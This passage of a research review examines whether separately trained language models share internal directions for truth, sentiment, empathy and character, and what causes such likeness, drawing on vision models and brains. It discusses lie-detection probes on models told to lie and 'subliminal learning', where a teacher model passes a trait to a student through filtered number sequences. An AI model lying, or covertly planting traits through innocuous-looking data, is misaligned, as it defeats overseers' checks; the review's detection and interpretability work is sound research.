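Correspondence is easiest to show between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied a truth probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. The probe classified statements about cities with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model itself. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) similarly transfers scores for truth-related attention heads from base models to their fine-tuned descendants. Because the fine-tuned models started from the base models' weights, these results show that fine-tuning preserves a direction, but not that separately trained models learn the same one.

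Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran the most careful test across model families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on true and false answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and on positive and negative reviews. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for truth or sentiment.

A direction has to be carried differently depending on its use. Suppose the map from model A to model B is *h*_B ≈ *Mh*_A + *b*. A steering vector *v* is a change in activations, so the constant *b* cancels and the vector becomes *Mv*. A probe *w* gives an activation the score *w*·*h*_A. To use it in B, one needs the separately fitted map back, *h*_A ≈ *Nh*_B + *c*, which gives

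*w*·*h*_A ≈ (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_B + constant

and so the probe becomes *N*ᵀ*w*.

Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In all 12 combinations of concept and ordered pair of models, the carried probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. For example, if the target's probe had an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe 0.90, the carried probe would have kept 0.40/0.47, or 85%. This scale makes the losses look small because the target probes were close to perfect. On a scale that spreads out high scores, the carried probes kept 65–79%.

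Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations for the two classes. Vectors carried over from another model had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, when both were applied at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral text equally. Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Within each model, the best direction for probing also differed from the best direction for steering, even for a single set of questions. Steering with the best truth probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference between averages.

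This is good evidence that truth directions correspond across families, at least partly. The neutral maps couldn't have learned the concept from labels, and a probe carried over to a model with no matching direction would have scored near chance. Probes for truth and sentiment both did well, so there is no sign that agreement collapses for more abstract concepts, though neither concept is very concrete. The losses may come partly from the maps, which fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. True and false answers may also differ in style, and a wording-only baseline like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* would show how much of the transfer depends on style.

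*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that a linear map can transfer steering vectors for various concepts between models. A map could also transfer vectors for concepts it wasn't fitted on, and vectors from small models could steer larger ones. The paper concludes that there is a "fundamental universality" in how models encode concepts, but its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It compares models steered with transferred vectors to unsteered models, which doesn't show how much of the target model's own vector a transferred one reproduces.

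A difference in prompt length can make models appear to agree about lying. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which makes models of different widths comparable. A lie-detection probe trained on one of three small models detected lies in the other two with an average AUROC of 0.933. But the prompts that told the models to lie were longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM stayed at 0.87–0.90, while for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to almost 0, meaning that the probe ranked nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding also had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, so its result remains unresolved. The experiment used only 24 facts, and the models lied on instruction.

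### Moral reasoning, empathy and character

Probes can fail to transfer between models that have the same features. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for ethical frameworks on one model and tested them on another, using a Llama and a Qwen model. The transferred probes performed 32.5–47.6% worse than probes trained on the target model, and no better than guessing from how common each framework was. The paper concludes that model-specific components dominate, but it describes no map between the two models' activation spaces. Without one, the probes would be expected to fail even if the models had identical features along different directions.

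*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) reports that separate probes in three models distinguished empathic from task-focused replies almost perfectly. On the same 12 new texts, the Phi-3 probe's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, but the Qwen and Dolphin probes' scores had correlations of only −0.06 and 0.18. Cadile attributes this to the models' different coordinates, but these can't explain it, because each probe read its own model's activations and only the scores had to agree. The probes had probably learned different clues to empathy. Cadile suggests that the Phi-3 probe may have detected a lack of focus on the task. With only 12 texts, the margin of error for the two low correlations includes a true correlation of 0.5. The study therefore shows that each model has some direction that works on the test pairs, but doesn't settle whether those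 directions correspond across models.

Research on the characters that models play offers stronger evidence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over the answers to get a vector for each role, then found the directions along which these vectors varied most. Because all three models played the same roles, the researchers could compare these directions by checking whether the same roles lay at the same ends, without a map between the models' activation spaces.

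The models nearly always agreed on the first direction, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Roles close to an ordinary AI assistant, such as consultant, were at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other. Steering models towards the second end made them more willing to take on other identities, so the direction affects behaviour. A separate analysis of 240 character traits also gave a main direction, which ran from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter.

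Agreement was lower on the next two directions. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but both correlated with Gemma at below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. Sentences showed a similar pattern, with good agreement on the largest differences and less on smaller ones. Some of the drop could be an artefact, because two models may share a plane of variation but divide it into different axes. Comparing the three-dimensional spaces as a whole would test this.

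Lu and colleagues therefore show correspondence for one broad direction, but not for each of the 240 traits. The models may also agree partly because a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in style and vocabulary, and because their developers trained all three to behave as assistants. Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, since the base version of Gemma had nearly the same directions when it processed the trained version's answers. The sycophancy vector that Jiralerspong and Bricken carried from Llama to Qwen is more direct evidence of correspondence for a single trait. They also found political features in only one model, so correspondence has exceptions.

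All these comparisons used models whose activations are openly available, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. Wu and Khosla, whose largest models have about 7 billion parameters, say that closed and much larger models are untested. It is still unknown whether the largest closed models share directions for truth, deception or character with one another or with open models. To find out, developers would have to compare activations on the same texts or let outside researchers do so.

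## What the likeness comes from

Where separately trained models agree, at least four causes could explain it. The models may have learned about the same world, been trained on the same text (some of it written by other models), used similar architectures, or started from the same weights. The Platonic and natural-abstraction accounts emphasize the world, but the other causes are hard to rule out because current models have so much in common. For example, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on Wikipedia, books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

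The causes make different predictions about what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | Prediction if this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Train one model on street scenes and the other on satellite images | The models become less alike, even with equal amounts of data |
| Shared text | Give the models different documents about the same subjects | The models become less alike, but more alike again if both also read text by the same third model |
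| Architecture | Train a Transformer and a Mamba model on the same text | The models become less alike |
| Initial weights | Change the seed | The models become less alike |

If the world is the main cause, most of the likeness should remain when the other three causes change. All four could contribute, so the aim is to find out how much each adds. The training task is another factor, but it varies little among language models because nearly all of them learn to predict the next token.

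### Shared data and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and task on examples drawn from the same dataset, and varied the share of examples the two models had in common from none to all. They used image classifiers, an image generator and language models. As the share rose, the two models' representations became more alike, as measured by CKA, in nearly every case, even on test data from a different dataset.

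The experiment can't separate the effect of shared text from the effect of a shared world, because even the pairs of models with no training examples in common learned about the same things. For example, two language models trained on different halves of a collection of children's stories both learned from simple stories in the same style.

The team also varied the task while keeping the data fixed, using images that combined a coloured shape with a digit. In the least similar pairs, one network identified the shape and the other the digit. In the most similar pairs, both networks identified the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike, which supports Huh and colleagues' argument that shared tasks push models towards similar representations. But the number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so finer labels may explain some of the increase in CKA. Testing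 two networks that both identify only the shape would help separate these effects, since they would share their whole task but have only eight classes.

Sharing both data and tasks had the most consistent effect, with one exception. When the team increased the number of classes two networks shared, CKA fell for two of the image datasets if the test images came from the same dataset. They attribute this to a wider spread of activations in networks trained on more varied classes.

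Shared training data can include text written by another model. If two developers train on answers from the same chatbot, their models may pick up its way of organising a subject, whether or not it is accurate. For instance, the models could represent honesty similarly because both learned from the chatbot's explanations of it. Measuring the overlap in ordinary web pages would not detect this effect, so a test would have to add text from one model to both training sets and measure how the models' similarity changes.

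### Models that each know one language

Models trained on different languages could show whether representations are still alike when the models share no training text. Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose such a test in *Linguistic Universals*, using Goldfish, a set of GPT-style models for 350 languages. Each model was trained on a single language, and all have the same architecture and training budget but share no vocabulary or weights.

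Zhou and Salhan's method builds on Lan and colleagues' pairing of SAE latents, but each model processes the same sentences in its own language. In each layer, the method pairs two models' latents one to one to maximize the total correlation between their activations. The average correlation is the alignment score. Zhou and Salhan plan to compare scores across layers and check whether they are higher for related languages.

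Zhou and Salhan expected features for punctuation and numerals to appear in every language, but their paper describes only the method and reports no alignment scores. So it doesn't establish whether the features match better than chance, which layers match best, or whether related languages agree more. The shared-grammar theory of Doshi and colleagues predicts the best match in the middle layers, but their test with separate networks used artificial languages.

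One planned baseline for the forthcoming results shuffles the sentences for one model, which breaks the link between translations and gives a useful chance level. Another shuffles the order of the latents before pairing them, but this would leave the score unchanged because the pairing step finds the same partners in any order. The scores also need a ceiling from a same-model comparison.

A high score would rule out a shared vocabulary as the cause of the likeness, and make it much less likely that the models are alike because they memorised the same documents. It wouldn't prove that the world is the cause, because the models share an architecture and text in one language often includes translations from another.

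### Architecture

Architecture seems to make only a modest difference to individual features when the text is held fixed. In the earlier comparison of Pythia and Mamba, changing the architecture weakened the match between latents less than changing the seed did.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested four models and reached a different conclusion. Three of them, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoders, in which each token can use information only from earlier tokens. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder, in which each token can also use information from later ones.

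| Middle layers | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Two decoders | 0.16–0.42 | 0.19–0.43 |
| A decoder and the FLAN-T5 encoder | 0.01–0.11 | 0.10–0.40 |

Whether models were decoders or encoders predicted their CKA similarity better than which company trained them or where their data came from. The neighbour scores overlap too much to support this, and Cárdenas Piepereit calls them inconclusive.

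The CKA result is also weak evidence about company and data. The four models come from four different companies, so there is no same-company pair for comparison. FLAN-T5 is also the only encoder, and it differs from the others in both architecture and training objective. CKA itself behaved oddly in this experiment. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, it fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 afterwards, an extreme version of the drop that Usama and Chang found, while the neighbour score rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large activations distort CKA in the trained models.

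A much larger comparison of image models found no clear effect of architecture. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions. Each dimension rates how strongly each of 22,248 photographs of objects expresses some property, such as being food. They matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models, and defined a dimension's universality as its average agreement with its matches in the other models, corrected for chance.

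Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, the type of architecture explained an estimated 7% of the variation in universality. This effect wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error reached 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible. Training set size, model size and accuracy made no clear difference either, although Huh and colleagues would have expected larger and more accurate models to share more. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, those that recognised objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that did simpler visual tasks such as removing noise.

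However, these tests compare how much each group of models has in common with all the others, so they don't show whether two models of the same type are especially alike. Both groups could have similar average scores even if Transformers mostly resembled other Transformers and convolutional networks other convolutional networks. A more direct test would compare pairs of models of the same type with pairs of different types.

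### Initial weights and subliminal learning

Models that start from the same trained weights can pass traits to each other through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answers that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes developed the same trait when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

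A short calculation shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that produced the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

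δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore pull the student towards the whole of the teacher's change, including the part that concerns cats. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and its outputs already differ for other reasons, so this guarantee disappears.

If two models had exactly the same code, numbers that nudged one model towards cats should do the same to the other. The failure of subliminal learning between different base models is therefore evidence against a fully shared code. But the models could still share features for cats and numbers. Because of superposition, strengthening one feature can slightly strengthen another. The direction for the number 87 might lean slightly towards the direction for cats in one model and slightly away from it in another. Subliminal learning could depend on such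 accidental overlaps even if every important feature in one model had a counterpart in the other.

Later experiments make the failure between models harder to interpret, because transfer is fragile even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the role of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models. LoRA freezes a weight table *W*₀ and learns a correction:

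*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits the correction's complexity. Transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank also depended on the trait. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Llama 3.1 showed no transfer.

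The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that identified the student as Qwen. When they tested the student with the same instruction, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. This fell to 19.9% when the instruction identified it as ChatGPT. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

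A failure between two different models might therefore come from a poor choice of rank, as well as from a difference in their features. The effect disappears when all the weights change, which also shows the limits of the calculation above. That calculation gives the direction of one small step but not how far the student will move. The teacher's trait in these experiments also came from a prompt instead of a change in its weights, so the calculation applies only if the prompt acts much like a weight change.

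### Comparisons with brains

Brains are useful for testing whether the likeness comes from the world, because they differ from artificial networks in architecture, initial connections and training data. If a brain and an image classifier represent photographs similarly, the reason can't be shared training files or a shared random seed.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from image networks. It used linear maps to predict each dimension's values from the activations of each of the other networks in a set, and defined the dimension's universality as the median correlation between predicted and actual values. It then predicted each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes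 in blood flow.

Chen and Bonner analysed sets of networks that varied in one respect at a time:

| What varied | Networks | Correlation between universality and similarity to brains | After controlling for how much each dimension varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. But a small group appeared across the networks and matched the brain well. Fewer than ten dimensions per network were enough to preserve most of that network's similarity to the brain. The universal dimensions came from all depths of the networks, so they weren't limited to edges and curves.

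The correlations alone don't show that the networks learned these dimensions. Untrained networks had a higher correlation of 0.84, or 0.50 after the same control, because random filters also preserve some of the structure of photographs. Training changed the level of similarity. The dimensions shared by trained networks matched the brain much better than those shared by untrained networks.

*Universality of Representation in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) also reported a link between what models share and what brains represent. Mahner and colleagues cite it as evidence that shared structure matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model. In their own study, image models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (*r* = 0.74).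 They then split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half, and used each half to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal half predicted 42% of choices and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Their results also suggest that, in the last layers of image models, agreement is greater for kinds of object than for visual details. People found a meaning such as "animals" or "food" in about 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes mixed with a visual property, but saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. Even the most universal dimensions, however, reached only 64% of the agreement between repeated runs on the same model, and the less universal dimensions contributed about as much as the more universal ones to each model's similarities between images.

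A more direct test of the world's effect is to change a network's training images. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three networks with the same architecture from scratch, each on 10 million images of a different kind: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to human brains during training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs ended up the most similar. Its advantage appeared even in the first visual area of the cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

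This fits the view that some visual structure is common to very different environments and that the rest depends on what the learner sees. Model size had a much smaller effect. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as models grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Training mattered more, raising the largest model's correlation from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages include many parts of the brain that the model predicts poorly, and the correlation at the best-predicted point reached 0.45. Raugel and colleagues tested only one family of models, and their brain recordings can't resolve fine detail.

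Experience also seems to shape representations in the brain. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) compared 394 twins and found that their representations were less heritable than the layout of their brain areas, and were sensitive to the environment they grew up in. This resembles two networks that place similar features in different neurons. However, a twin study can't isolate the effect of particular visual experiences.

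Brains and networks still differ substantially. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 image networks with human brain scans using RSA, a stricter test than a linear map. Some networks fully captured the brain's lower-level representations of real objects, but none fully captured the higher-level ones, whatever their architecture or training. *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some features more strongly than others because of how complex those features are or how common they are in the data, so a comparison with the brain may mostly reflect the strongly represented features.

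The brain comparisons also don't show whether the likeness comes from the world or from human interests. People choose what to photograph and which objects to label, so a network trained on their photographs learns about the world partly as people divide it up. That may explain some of its likeness to a human brain. Macaques provide a partial check because they don't label photographs, but the researchers still tested them on objects that people had chosen. All of these results concern vision, so none of them shows that language models share concepts such as honesty because of how the world is.

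### An experiment to separate the causes

The ideal experiment would train many models from scratch, varying each factor separately and in combination. Researchers could then compare the models using calibrated neighbour scores, SAEs whose ceiling they have measured, and transfer of directions for particular concepts. The concepts should range from letters and punctuation to truth and honesty, because models might represent some concepts alike because they share training text, and others because of the world itself. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a Transformer and a Mamba model can't start from exactly the same weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes.

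Researchers have already done parts of this experiment:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Closest existing work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Architecture and data | GPT-2, Pythia and image classifiers | Abstract concepts |
| Architecture | Data and task | Pythia and Mamba; ImageNet classifiers | Larger language models |
| Documents | Architecture and subject matter | Small models with controlled overlap | Language models trained on separate parts of the web |
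| Language | Architecture and training budget | The design for single-language models | Alignment scores |
| Text from other models | All other training data | Single traits passed from teacher to student | The effect on overall likeness |
| World | Architecture and amount of data | Photographs, satellite images and cells | The same test for text |

For text, researchers could write two versions of a collection of stories, with the same people, places and words but different patterns of events. Honest characters might usually lose their friends in one version and keep them in the other. If a model's concept of honesty depends on what happens to honest characters in its training stories, models trained on different versions should differ more in how they represent honesty than models trained on the same version with different random seeds.

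For images, part of the work needs no new training. Raugel and colleagues compared their three networks with brains, but one could also compare the networks with each other on the same photographs. The scores would be most informative alongside scores for two networks trained on the same kind of image from different seeds. If architecture caused most of the likeness, changing the kind of training image should lower the scores only slightly.
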